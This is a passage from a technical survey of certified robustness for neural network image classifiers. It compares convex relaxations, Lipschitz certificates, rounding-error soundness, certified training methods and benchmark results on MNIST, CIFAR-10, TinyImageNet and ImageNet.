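| Linear programming, certified | 12.31% | Not reported |
| Second-order cone relaxation, certified | 52.31% | 19 seconds |
| Semidefinite programming, certified | 86.15% | 5.5 hours |
| Correct under PGD | 90.00% | Not reported |

The smallest sample that gives all four percentages is 130 images. At 5.5 hours each, the semidefinite programs for that many images would take about 30 days.

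The three relaxations differ in how much of the relationship between neurons they preserve. The linear program treats every ReLU separately. In the two-neuron example above, z₁ can reach the upper edge of its triangle only if x₁ and x₂ are both 1 or both −1, while z₂ can reach its upper edge only if one input is 1 and the other is −1. No input meets both conditions, but the linear program allows z₁ and z₂ to be on their upper edges at once.

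Semidefinite programming uses products of variables, as it did for equilibrium networks. Every ReLU satisfies z² = zv. If we add this equation for the two neurons and write p = z₁ + z₂ and q = z₁ − z₂, we get

(p − x₁)² + (q − x₂)² = x₁² + x₂²

The right side is at most 2, so p is at most x₁ + √2, which is at most 2.41. The semidefinite program gives exactly this bound. It proves a margin of at least 0.09, which is enough to certify the prediction. The linear program's bound on the margin was −0.5, and the exact margin is 0.5.

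For the MNIST network, the semidefinite program tracks about 825,000 products among 784 inputs and 500 neurons. The cone relaxation tracks only some of them, at most 32 per hidden layer in the paper's baseline setting. It gives each selected product its own variable, bounds that variable using the intervals of the two factors, and requires its square to be at most the product of the factors' squares. Maleki and colleagues prove that adding products never loosens the bound. They also prove that the cone bound lies between the other two if all three use the same intervals and linear constraints.

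Because the network has only one hidden layer, the interval for the value entering each neuron is exact. The linear program's looseness therefore comes entirely from how it relaxes the ReLUs, not from errors that build up over layers. The linear program fails to certify at least 74% of the images even though they are robust. The semidefinite program certifies these, so accounting for relations between variables matters a great deal here.

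The increase from 12.31% to 52.31% may overstate how much a few products help. Maleki and colleagues ran the cone and semidefinite programs in an optimisation solver but ran the linear method in PyTorch, following Wong and Kolter's 2018 method. That method can also produce a quick bound without solving the linear program to its optimum. If the experiment used the quick bound, some of the improvement came from better optimisation. This is more likely given that, on a small convolutional MNIST network at radius 0.01, the linear method certified no images and the cone relaxation certified 86.67%.

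The last step, from the semidefinite program's certified accuracy of 86.15% to the 90.00% accuracy under PGD, may be due more to adversarial examples that PGD missed than to looseness in the semidefinite program. Tjeng and colleagues tested a network with the same size and type of training at the same radius. PGD found adversarial examples for 11.51% of the images, while their verifier found them for at least 14.36%. If PGD missed them for a similar share of images here, the semidefinite program's certified accuracy is within about one percentage point of the exact value.

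Maleki and colleagues cut the average time from 5.5 hours to 45 minutes by applying the three methods to each rival class in order of running time and using a faster version of the semidefinite step. Certified accuracy stayed at 86.15%.

On networks trained for certification, the gap between certified accuracy and accuracy under attack can disappear. One MNIST network was trained with linear relaxations at radius 0.1. At that radius, the cone relaxation certified 94.67% of 300 images and PGD also left 94.67% correctly classified, so the exact robust accuracy on those images must be 94.67%. A small gap at the training radius may not persist at larger radii. At radius 0.15, the same network had a certified accuracy of 7.33% and an accuracy under attack of 34.33%.

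α,β-CROWN certified only 93.33% of the images at radius 0.1, less than the cone relaxation, although a complete verifier would eventually certify every robust image. It had a limit of 120 seconds per problem and an older graphics card with 12 GB of memory. At radius 0.15 it ran out of memory.

### Lipschitz certificates and attacks

In an example from Brau and colleagues, a ResNet-56 classifies an image with a margin of 10.2 but loses all of it within an ℓ2 distance of about 0.07, so no sound certificate for the image can exceed that distance. For the certified radius M(x)/(√2·L) to stay within it, even the exact Lipschitz constant L must be at least 103.

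The second network in their example has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1, so a margin of only 0.34 gives it a certified radius of about 0.24. This margin is thirty times smaller than the ResNet-56's, yet the certified radius is more than three times the distance at which the ResNet-56 fails. The example gives only an upper limit on the ResNet-56's exact radius and a lower limit on the second network's, so it does not measure how conservative either certificate is. The second network's exact radius could be much larger than 0.24.

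Attacks on whole test sets give some idea of how conservative a certifier is. Tobler, Syeda and Murray (2025), in *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)*, trained an MNIST network with eight hidden layers to have a small Lipschitz bound. At an ℓ2 radius of 0.3, their certifier proved that the network's answer was stable for 95.74% of the test images, whether or not the answer was correct. Several attacks left the answer unchanged for 97.46%, so at most 1.72% of the images were stable but not certified.

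The gap is much larger on CIFAR-10. In *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, Murray (2026) examined a network from the same study at an ℓ2 radius of 0.141. The certifier certified 46.12% of the test images, and attacks changed the network's prediction for at least 33.4%. The remaining 20.5% were neither certified nor successfully attacked. Murray takes this as a sign that the global Lipschitz bound is loose, although stronger attacks might succeed on some of these images.

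None of these results gives the ratio of certified to exact radius. The small accuracy gap on MNIST does not imply a ratio near 1, as the example of network A showed. Measured ratios seem to be rare for Lipschitz-constrained networks of realistic size, probably because finding the exact radius requires a complete verifier. Tjeng and colleagues' figure of less than half applies to small networks without a Lipschitz constraint.

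### Certificates that claim too much

A certified radius can also come close to the radius found by an attack because the certificate is wrong. Underestimating the Lipschitz constant L increases every certified radius, and in a table of results this looks the same as a tighter method. Comparing tightness therefore only makes sense among sound methods.

GloRo, for example, falsely reported a certified accuracy of 98.42% at an ℓ2 radius of 1.58. To get this result, Tobler and colleagues trained an ordinary MNIST network with an accuracy of 98.45%, then repeatedly halved the weights in its second-to-last layer and doubled those in the last. This hardly affects the network's output or its true Lipschitz constant, but a bug in GloRo's code made the computed constants far too small. Tobler and colleagues found adversarial examples within the certified radius for 8,682 of the certified images, so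 at most 13.18% of the 10,000 test images can be robust. Without these attacks, the certificate would have appeared almost perfect, since the certified accuracy was only 0.03 points below the network's ordinary accuracy.

They found two more errors in the same code. If an input's class scores were all equal, the program certified it at every radius, even though the margin was zero. For networks with extremely small weights, rounding could produce a Lipschitz constant of zero.

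Even bug-free code can be unsound if it relies on power iteration, because the estimate approaches the norm from below. For example, a matrix that keeps one coordinate unchanged and multiplies the other by 0.9 has norm 1. Starting from the vector (1, 1), power iteration gives 0.951 at first and 0.962 after one step. If ten layers of norm 1 each had an estimate of 0.962, the product of the estimates would be 0.68 instead of 1, and the certified radius would be 48% too large. The radius might still be valid because the product bound is often very loose, but this is not guaranteed.

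Tobler and colleagues avoid this with Gram iteration, which approaches the norm from above, so stopping early makes the certificate weaker but not unsound. The method repeatedly replaces a matrix M with MᵀM, which squares the norm each time. It then computes the square root of the sum of the squared entries, which is never less than the norm, and takes further square roots to undo the squaring. For the same matrix, the estimates after one to four steps are 1.134, 1.046, 1.011 and 1.001.

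### Rounding in the network itself

A correct Lipschitz constant L holds for a network computed in exact real arithmetic, but computers round after every operation. Rounding can change the output by a fixed amount however close two inputs are, so no finite L holds for the network as executed.

Murray tested whether the certificate's conservatism is large enough to cover the rounding, using three networks from the study by Tobler and colleagues and their formally verified certifier. In ordinary 32-bit arithmetic, Murray found false certificates for all three networks, but only at radii between about 0.00000004 and 0.000002. At the standard radii, a search for 8-bit images that refuted a certificate found none.

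An attacker who controls the weights can make the problem serious. Murray added 1,000,000 to every neuron in the last hidden layer of the MNIST network and changed the output biases to cancel it. In exact arithmetic, this has almost no effect. But 32-bit floating-point numbers near a million are 1/16 apart, so the rounding errors become large compared with the margins. The network's accuracy fell only from 98.40% to 98.33%, and the certifier still certified 9,549 test images at radius 0.3. For 24 of them, Murray found another image within that radius that the network classified differently. Similar changes produced 204 false certificates on Fashion MNIST, a set of clothing images, and 370 on CIFAR-10.

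Complete verifiers have the same weakness because their results are exact only for the mathematical network, which may behave differently from the deployed program. *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) tested networks with hidden backdoors that exploit the arithmetic of the deployed system. A branch-and-bound method from the α,β-CROWN framework detected one backdoor and correctly reported 0% robust accuracy. It missed all the others, for which it wrongly reported 97%.

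The verification competition has also changed how it handles rounding. In earlier years it accepted counterexamples that violated the limits by up to a small tolerance, so one verifier could prove a property, another could refute it, and both could count as correct. Since 2026, a counterexample must satisfy the stated limits exactly to overrule a proof. An incorrect answer loses 150 points, while a correct one earns 10. Two benchmarks test soundness directly. One contains counterexamples that are hard to find with ordinary attacks, and the other encodes logic problems whose answers are known.

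An attack can refute a certificate but can't confirm one. If errors raise the certified accuracy from 60% to 68% while the accuracy under attack is 70%, comparing the two percentages won't reveal the errors, because the certified accuracy is still the lower one. Searching for adversarial examples inside each certified radius is a better test, but only a proof that covers the code and its arithmetic can establish that the certificates are correct.

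### What the repairs cost

Replacing power iteration with Gram iteration reduced accuracy very little. On the MNIST network, the verified certifier covered 95.74% of the images, compared with 95.76% for GloRo's unverified code. On CIFAR-10, the certified accuracy was 0.22 points lower. The main drawback was computing time. Tobler and colleagues used exact fractions to avoid rounding, so computing the norms took about 20 minutes for Fashion MNIST and many hours for CIFAR-10. Murray performs most of this calculation in 64-bit arithmetic and adds a proven bound on the rounding error, which reduces the time for CIFAR-10 to 19.5 seconds.

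Allowing for rounding in the network can reduce certified accuracy more. Murray's test requires the margin to exceed the usual Lipschitz term plus a bound on the rounding errors at x and throughout the ball around it. A second version tightens this bound by also running the network in 64-bit arithmetic and measuring the values in each layer. The table gives certified accuracy for 32-bit networks.

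| Dataset and ℓ2 radius | Rounding ignored | Rounding included | Rounding included, with measurements |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.3 | 95.40% | 95.17% | 95.31% |
| Fashion MNIST, 0.25 | 79.54% | 78.47% | 79.08% |
| CIFAR-10, 0.141 | 35.95% | 16.96% | 27.52% |

In the first version, certified accuracy falls by more than half on CIFAR-10 but by less than one point on a set of handwritten characters, even though the two networks have the same hidden layers. The loss is greater on CIFAR-10 because its images have larger norms, which increases the bound on the rounding errors, and because the radius is smaller. On average, the allowance for rounding was 1.09 times the Lipschitz term for CIFAR-10 and 0.08 times for the characters. In 64-bit arithmetic, accounting for rounding removes no certificates on any of the networks tested.

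Linear relaxations can lose even more because they have to allow for rounding at every product in the calculation. Murray compared the Lipschitz certifier on an ℓ2 ball with DeepPoly, a relaxation similar to CROWN, on a smaller ℓ∞ ball inside it. On CIFAR-10, DeepPoly had the higher certified accuracy, 41.26%, when both methods ignored rounding. With an allowance for 32-bit rounding, its accuracy fell to 3.00%, and even this allowance was too small to be fully sound. On this network, which method has the higher certified accuracy depends on whether the certificates account for rounding.

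## Certified accuracy when each network is trained for its own certificate

A bound that is loose on ordinary networks can be almost exact on a network trained for it. To train for a certificate, researchers compute the loss from the certified lower bounds on the score differences instead of the actual differences. Gradient descent can then lower the loss by making the network more robust or by moving the weights to values for which the bound is tighter. A benchmark result therefore describes a network and its bound together, and high certified accuracy doesn't show that the bound would be tight on other networks.

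### Robustness and tightness both improve

In their 2022 workshop paper, Jafarpour and colleagues trained NEMONs on the mixed monotone bound. They trained normally for the first ten epochs. Over the next ten, they raised the training radius from 0 to 0.1 and the weight of the certified loss from 0 to 0.75. They left the remaining weight on the ordinary loss because training on the certified loss alone can be unstable.

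On MNIST at an ℓ∞ radius of 0.1, average certified accuracy rose from 0% with ordinary training to 83.13% with training for the certificate. Accuracy under a PGD attack was 85.84% for the latter networks, so their exact robust accuracy lies within a range of 2.71 points. Most of the rise came from more robust networks rather than a tighter certificate. The ordinarily trained networks scored only 8.04% under the same attack, so exact robust accuracy rose by at least 75 points, while the gap between certified accuracy and accuracy under attack shrank only from 8 points to about 3.

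In *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026) give clearer evidence that training tightens the bounds. They first trained a network on adversarial examples, then used it as a teacher for a second network with the same architecture. The student's loss included bounds from interval bound propagation (IBP). They tested both networks with AutoAttack, a standard set of strong attacks, and with the complete verifier α,β-CROWN.

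| Dataset and ℓ∞ radius | Teacher under attack | Teacher certified | Student under attack | Student certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.3 | 93.83% | About 0% | 94.64% | 93.98% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 72.41% | About 0% | 68.39% | 65.08% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 41.99% | About 0% | 36.69% | 35.84% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | 33.16% | About 0% | 31.14% | 28.19% |

In the last three rows, the student does worse under attack than its teacher, but α,β-CROWN certifies far more of the student's predictions. The teachers' zeros are rough estimates, because Melis and colleagues tried only ten images per teacher. The verifier certified none of them within 1,000 seconds each. A verifier that could certify a quarter of all images would still fail on all ten about 6% of the time, but a quarter is far below the student's 65.08% on CIFAR-10 at 2/255.

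### Lipschitz training for equilibrium networks

Jafarpour and colleagues also trained NEMONs for a Lipschitz certificate by adding λ times the ℓ∞ Lipschitz bound to the loss. Larger values of λ raised certified accuracy but lowered accuracy on unperturbed images. Certified accuracy remained far below accuracy under attack.

The networks trained on the mixed monotone bound were more accurate and more robust than the Lipschitz networks, but each epoch took 23.9 seconds instead of 9.8. The comparison somewhat favours them because they trained for 40 epochs and the Lipschitz networks for 15. The Lipschitz penalty is also the same for every image and contains no target radius, so training keeps lowering the Lipschitz bound even after every image that matters is certified.

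In the original NEMON paper, Jafarpour and colleagues compared three convolutional NEMONs with one of Winston and Kolter's monotone-operator networks on CIFAR-10. They trained one NEMON without a Lipschitz penalty and two with λ set to 0.00001 and 0.0001. All three had higher certified accuracy against ℓ∞ perturbations than the monotone-operator network.

The conversion from ℓ2 to ℓ∞ accounts for some of this advantage. The researchers converted the Lipschitz constant instead of the certified radius, the same choice that weakened the monotone-operator bound on the 87-neuron network. Here it made every certified radius 29% smaller than necessary. Even the better conversion is conservative for most networks. But the NEMONs also did better under a PGD attack, which involves no conversion, so they were probably more robust to ℓ∞ perturbations. The paper gives these results only as curves.

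### Why a loose bound can train a better network

Melis and colleagues report that training with tighter linear relaxations has consistently given worse results than training with IBP, even though a tighter bound is closer to the true worst-case loss. They cite an explanation by Jovanović and colleagues, who found that tighter relaxations can make the loss discontinuous and harder to minimise.

CROWN's bounds can change discontinuously with the weights. For each ReLU whose input could be positive or negative, CROWN bounds the function from below with a line. A common rule gives this line a slope of 1 if the neuron's input range extends further above zero than below it, and a slope of 0 otherwise. Suppose the upper limit of the range is 1 and a tiny change in the weights moves the lower limit from −1.01 to −0.99. The slope jumps from 0 to 1, and the lower bound on the neuron's output drops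 from 0 to −0.99, while IBP's lower bound is 0 in both cases. Such jumps can disrupt gradient descent, which relies on small changes in the weights having small effects on the loss.

Jovanović and colleagues are also concerned with sensitivity, which is how strongly the loss reacts to changes in the weights. CROWN's upper line has slope u/(u − l), where the limits l and u depend on the weights of all earlier layers, so one weight can affect the final bound through many ratios. IBP, by contrast, only multiplies by absolute weights, adds, and clips at zero.

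Mao and colleagues offer a second explanation, based on their measure of propagation tightness. Training on IBP bounds pushes the weights towards values for which intervals are nearly exact, while training on other relaxations does not. If a relaxation already handles cancellations between neurons, training on it does little to discourage them. IBP penalises these cancellations heavily, which makes the trained network easy to certify but limits the functions it can represent. Too strong a penalty lowers both clean and certified accuracy.

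Newer results show that the advantage of loose bounds depends on the radius. In *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026) retuned several training methods, including IBP and CROWN-IBP, with an automated search of up to 300 settings per method and benchmark. CROWN-IBP uses IBP for the hidden neurons and CROWN for the final scores. For each method, the table gives the listed setting with the highest certified accuracy, as measured by α,β-CROWN.

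| Dataset and ℓ∞ radius | IBP, clean | IBP, certified | CROWN-IBP, clean | CROWN-IBP, certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.3 | 98.52% | 94.00% | 97.94% | 93.25% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 69.18% | 55.99% | 76.33% | 60.94% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 50.98% | 35.35% | 52.47% | 34.41% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | 32.12% | 21.60% | 30.82% | 22.20% |

At 2/255 on CIFAR-10, training with the tighter bound raises clean accuracy by seven points and certified accuracy by five. At 8/255 it slightly lowers certified accuracy. The search could also mix the two bounds and change the mixture during training. The highest certified accuracy at 2/255 required keeping a substantial weight on CROWN-IBP until the end, while at 8/255 it required reducing that weight almost to zero. This may be because fewer neurons can change state in a small ball, so CROWN has fewer lines to choose and its loss is smoother.

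### Losses that combine attacks and intervals

The interval-based methods with the highest certified accuracy no longer train on a sound bound. They combine IBP, which overestimates the worst-case loss, with an attack, which underestimates it. Two of the best known are:

- MTL-IBP, which adds the loss on an adversarial example, with weight 1 − α, to the IBP loss, with weight α
- SABR, which finds an adversarial example and applies IBP to a small box around it instead of to the whole ball

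AD-CERT, the method Melis and colleagues propose, resembles MTL-IBP, but its attack term compares the student's class probabilities on the attacked image with the teacher's on the original. If the teacher assigns probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 to two classes, the target for the difference between the student's scores for those classes is log 9, about 2.2. Ordinary adversarial training has no such target, and its loss keeps falling as the margin grows. Melis and colleagues suggest that a finite target makes the loss smoother.

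None of these losses provides a certificate, so a separate verifier computes the certificates after training. The weight α controls how much the verifier can prove. On TinyImageNet, Melis and colleagues tried eight values of α between 0.0005 and 0.05. As α fell, clean accuracy and accuracy under attack rose, while certified accuracy rose at first and then dropped sharply.

Networks trained in this way need a powerful verifier. Kaulen and colleagues retrained several with their published settings and certified them with CROWN alone, without branch and bound. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, certified accuracy was 53.21% for IBP, 50.09% for MTL-IBP and 46.29% for SABR. The original publications, which used complete verifiers, report 63.24% for MTL-IBP and 62.84% for SABR. No verifier could certify the IBP network above 57.50%, its accuracy under attack. At this radius, plain IBP is therefore the best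 of the three when compute allows only a verifier like CROWN, but the worst with a complete verifier.

### Certified accuracies in the ℓ∞ norm

The table below lists strong recent results for ℓ∞ perturbations. SortNet's neurons sort their inputs, which keeps the network's ℓ∞ Lipschitz constant at 1. Its figures come from Zhang and colleagues, as reported by Melis and colleagues. The retuned networks are from Kaulen and colleagues.

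| Dataset and ℓ∞ radius | Network | Certified by | Clean | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | AD-CERT | α,β-CROWN | 99.25% | 98.53% |
| MNIST, 0.1 | SortNet | Lipschitz constant | 99.01% | 98.14% |
| MNIST, 0.1 | NEMON, 100 neurons | Mixed monotone bound | Plotted only | 83.13% |
| MNIST, 0.3 | IBP, retuned | α,β-CROWN | 98.52% | 94.00% |
| MNIST, 0.3 | AD-CERT | α,β-CROWN | 98.85% | 93.98% |
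| MNIST, 0.3 | SortNet | Lipschitz constant | 98.46% | 93.40% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | AD-CERT | α,β-CROWN | 79.21% | 65.08% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | SortNet | Lipschitz constant | 67.72% | 56.94% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | SortNet | Lipschitz constant | 54.84% | 40.39% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | AD-CERT | α,β-CROWN | 53.69% | 35.84% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | MTL-IBP, retuned | α,β-CROWN | 39.75% | 30.67% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | AD-CERT | α,β-CROWN | 40.06% | 28.19% |
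| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | SortNet | Lipschitz constant | 25.69% | 18.18% |

One of the competition networks that Ladner and colleagues tested reached a certified accuracy of 66.04% on CIFAR-10 at 2/255, slightly higher than AD-CERT's.

These results share a norm, so Lipschitz and interval-based training can be compared directly, and neither is always better. On CIFAR-10, SortNet's certified accuracy is 8 points below AD-CERT's at 2/255 but 4.5 points above it at 8/255, where its clean accuracy is also higher. SortNet avoids the limits that Zhang and colleagues proved for layer-by-layer ℓ∞ Lipschitz networks because its neurons compare several inputs at once. Its results are therefore weak evidence of how Lipschitz networks built from ordinary layers would perform.

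The NEMON is 15 points behind the other two MNIST networks at 0.1. It has only 100 neurons and no convolutional layers, and its certificate takes little computation. AD-CERT uses a seven-layer convolutional network and a verifier that runs for up to 1,000 seconds per image. The gap doesn't show how well larger equilibrium networks could do.

### How much of the progress is tuning

Many reported improvements are smaller than the effect of choosing better training settings. The CTBench benchmark (Mao, Balauca and Vechev, 2025) reimplements the main interval-based methods in one library and tunes each by grid search. In its tests on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, IBP reached a certified accuracy of 35.28%, and three newer methods reached between 35.25% and 35.41%. AD-CERT's 35.84% is only about half a percentage point higher than the result for well-tuned IBP, a method from 2018.

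Progress at small radii is larger. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, CTBench reports certified accuracies of 55.99% for IBP and 64.41% for MTL-IBP. But CTBench tuned only for certified accuracy, which can lower clean accuracy. Kaulen and colleagues instead looked for every setting at which neither accuracy could rise without lowering the other. Their best SABR networks had clean accuracies over two percentage points higher than those in CTBench, with slightly higher certified accuracy. SABR was usually better for high clean accuracy and MTL-IBP for high certified accuracy.

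Retuning raised MTL-IBP's certified accuracy on TinyImageNet from 27.73% to 30.67%, which is 2.5 points above AD-CERT, the method Melis and colleagues present as the best on this benchmark. AD-CERT beat the best earlier results for ReLU networks on CIFAR-10 and TinyImageNet by an average of 0.37 points. That lead may be due to chance, because Kaulen and colleagues found that results can vary between random seeds with a standard deviation of up to 0.5 points.

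Changing the set-up can matter even more. Melis and colleagues reran CC-DIST, another method that learns from a teacher, with their own teacher and most of AD-CERT's settings. CC-DIST then reached 59.80% certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 2/255, compared with 64.60% in its original publication. They acknowledge that further tuning could narrow the gap.

Researchers also commonly choose training settings by their accuracy on the test images, which makes the results look better than they would on new images. Kaulen and colleagues did the same to allow comparison with earlier results, then repeated the search on CIFAR-10 with a fifth of the training images set aside for tuning. Accuracy was lower for every method at 2/255 and almost always lower at 8/255. Training on fewer images may explain part of the drop.

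Verification also takes much of the computing time. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, certifying the best MTL-IBP networks took 1,311 hours with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. Lowering the limit to 100 seconds reduced this to 208 hours, and the same networks still came out best.

### 1-Lipschitz networks in the ℓ2 norm

If a network's ℓ2 Lipschitz constant is fixed at 1, its certificate is M(x)/√2, so training can improve the certificate only by increasing the margin M(x). To certify an image at a radius of 36/255, the margin must exceed √2 · 36/255, or about 0.2. Brau and colleagues describe several losses that train for such a margin. One subtracts the required margin from the correct class's score during training, so the network has to classify the image correctly even with the lower score. Another adds an extra class whose score is the highest rival score plus the required margin. The image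 is certified exactly when the correct class outscores the extra one.

BRONet, from *Enhancing Certified Robustness via Block Reflector Orthogonal Layers and Logit Annealing Loss* (2025), builds orthogonal matrices from reflections. It takes a matrix V with independent columns and computes

Q = I − 2V(VᵀV)⁻¹Vᵀ

The matrix V(VᵀV)⁻¹Vᵀ projects a vector onto the space spanned by the columns of V. Subtracting twice this projection from the vector reverses the part in that space and leaves the rest unchanged, so the vector's length doesn't change. BRONet applies the formula to convolutions through a Fourier transform. Its first few layers aren't orthogonal, and training only penalises their Lipschitz constants, so the certificate also needs an upper bound on each constant.

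*LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) updates orthogonal matrices directly instead of computing them from free parameters. It starts with an orthogonal matrix X and multiplies it at each training step by exp(Δ), where Δ is a small skew-symmetric matrix. The exponential of a skew-symmetric matrix is orthogonal, so X remains orthogonal. Because Δ is small, the first few terms of the series I + Δ + Δ²/2 + … are usually enough to approximate exp(Δ). Once per epoch, the method replaces X with the nearest orthogonal matrix to remove accumulated errors.

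LipNeXt also replaces convolutions with shifts, which move some of the channels by one position. Hu and colleagues prove that a convolution must be a shift, possibly with a change of sign, if it acts on each channel separately, wraps around at the edges and preserves distances. For example, when a filter with two weights, a and b, is applied to a row of pixels, a single pixel of value 1 produces the outputs a and b, so a² + b² must equal 1. Two neighbouring pixels of value 1 produce a, a + b and b, whose squares add up to 2 + 2ab. This must equal 2, the sum of the squares of the inputs, so either a or b is zero. LipNeXt mixes the channels with orthogonal matrices before and after each shift.

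Every certificate in the next table comes from the margin and the network's Lipschitz bound, and computing it takes one forward pass per image. ImageNet is a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. Generated data are extra training images produced by a diffusion model.

| Dataset and ℓ2 radius | Network | Parameters | Generated data | Clean | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 36/255 | BRONet | 68 million | No | 81.6% | 70.6% |
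| CIFAR-10, 36/255 | LipNeXt | 64 million | No | 81.5% | 71.2% |
| CIFAR-10, 36/255 | LipNeXt | 256 million | No | 85.0% | 73.2% |
| CIFAR-10, 36/255 | BRONet | 68 million | Yes | 87.2% | 78.3% |
| CIFAR-10, 36/255 | LipNeXt | 512 million | Yes | 92.7% | 81.7% |
| ImageNet, 36/255 | BRONet | 86 million | No | 49.3% | 37.6% |
| ImageNet, 36/255 | BRONet | 86 million | Yes | 52.3% | 40.7% |
| ImageNet, 36/255 | LipNeXt | 2 billion | No | 57.0% | 41.2% |
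| ImageNet, 1 | LipNeXt | 2 billion | No | 41.0% | 22.4% |

LipNeXt has the highest certified accuracy in each setting, but much of its advantage comes from size. On CIFAR-10, it leads BRONet by 0.6 points when the two networks are similar in size. On ImageNet at radius 36/255, it leads BRONet trained with generated data by only half a point, despite having over 20 times as many parameters. LipNeXt's design may help mainly by making such large networks practical to train. On 400 ImageNet classes at radius 1, quadrupling the network's width raised certified accuracy from 22.9% to 30.0%. Increasing the depth helped only up to 64 blocks.

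LipNeXt's training uses 16-bit arithmetic, and Brau and colleagues caution that the validity of its Lipschitz constant therefore depends on the numerical precision of the whole procedure. Small errors could compound because a network with 32 blocks multiplies by 96 orthogonal matrices in sequence. If each had a norm of 1.001 instead of 1, the bound on the Lipschitz constant would be 1.10, and the correct certified radii would be about 9% smaller.

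### Why the two norms do not give one ranking

LipNeXt's 81.7% on CIFAR-10 is for an ℓ2 limit of 36/255 and AD-CERT's 65.08% is for an ℓ∞ limit of 2/255, so the gap doesn't show that Lipschitz certificates are better than interval bounds. The ℓ2 limit lets an attacker change a single colour value by 36/255, which the ℓ∞ limit forbids. The ℓ∞ limit lets the attacker change all 3,072 values by 2/255 at once, a change with a Euclidean length of about 111/255, three times the ℓ2 limit. Neither set of perturbations contains the other, so neither certificate implies the other.

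Converting the certificates to a common norm doesn't make the ranking fair, because a converted radius may be far smaller than the network's actual radius in that norm. A fair ranking would need tight bounds for both networks in the same norm. The two results also differ in network size and training data.

### Generated data and the choice of layer

Training on generated images improves certified accuracy more than most changes to the network do. For BRONet on CIFAR-10, with the number of parameters unchanged, it raised certified accuracy by 7.7 points at 36/255 and 12 points at 108/255, and clean accuracy by 5.6 points.

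Large networks benefit from generated data because they otherwise overfit the training images. Without generated data, increasing LipNeXt from 64 million to 256 million parameters raised clean accuracy from 81.5% to 85.0% but lowered certified accuracy at radius 108/255 from 45.9% to 43.3%. With generated data, the larger network's certified accuracy at that radius was 54.9%.

Brau and colleagues cite a study by Prach and Lampert in which doubling the CIFAR-10 training set added about 5% to certified accuracy. Each further gain of that size therefore needs twice as many new images as the last.

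The choice of orthogonal layer matters much less than the original publications suggest when networks have similar sizes and training data. For six types of layer, the best published certified accuracy without generated data ranged from 61.4% to 70.6% on CIFAR-10 at 36/255. Hu and colleagues reproduce a comparison in which the BRONet researchers trained these six and one other with generated data and between 59 million and 83 million parameters. The range narrowed to 76.4% to 78.3%, and the Cayley transform, which had the lowest published result, came within 0.6 points of the best.

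Prach and colleagues made a broader controlled comparison in *1-Lipschitz Layers Compared*, which covers memory use and speed as well as certified accuracy. Brau and colleagues conclude from it that residual connections improve performance, but they think the best layer depends on the available memory and computing time and on the target radius.

### The loss of clean accuracy

Melis and colleagues' results show how much clean accuracy a network loses when interval-based training makes it certifiable. The teacher and student have the same architecture, and the teacher is already trained for robustness.

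| Dataset and ℓ∞ radius | Teacher, clean | Student, clean | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | 99.47% | 99.25% | 0.22 points |
| MNIST, 0.3 | 99.43% | 98.85% | 0.58 points |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 88.67% | 79.21% | 9.46 points |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 73.55% | 53.69% | 19.86 points |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | 46.78% | 40.06% | 6.72 points |

On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, the student's accuracy under attack is only 5.3 points lower than the teacher's, so the teacher was already not robust on most of the images that the student newly misclassifies. The loss in clean accuracy also depends on the teacher. It would be about 25 points if measured against a different adversarially trained network with the same architecture, which had a clean accuracy of 78.95%.

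1-Lipschitz networks also lose clean accuracy, and they lose more when trained for a larger radius. On ImageNet, the 2-billion-parameter LipNeXt has a clean accuracy of 57.0% when trained for a radius of 36/255 and 41.0% when trained for a radius of 1. AOL shows a similar tradeoff on CIFAR-10. Its clean accuracy is 71.6%, ten points below that of the 64-million-parameter LipNeXt, and it certifies fewer images than LipNeXt at a radius of 36/255 (64.0% compared with 71.2%) but more at 108/255 (49.0% compared with 45.9%).
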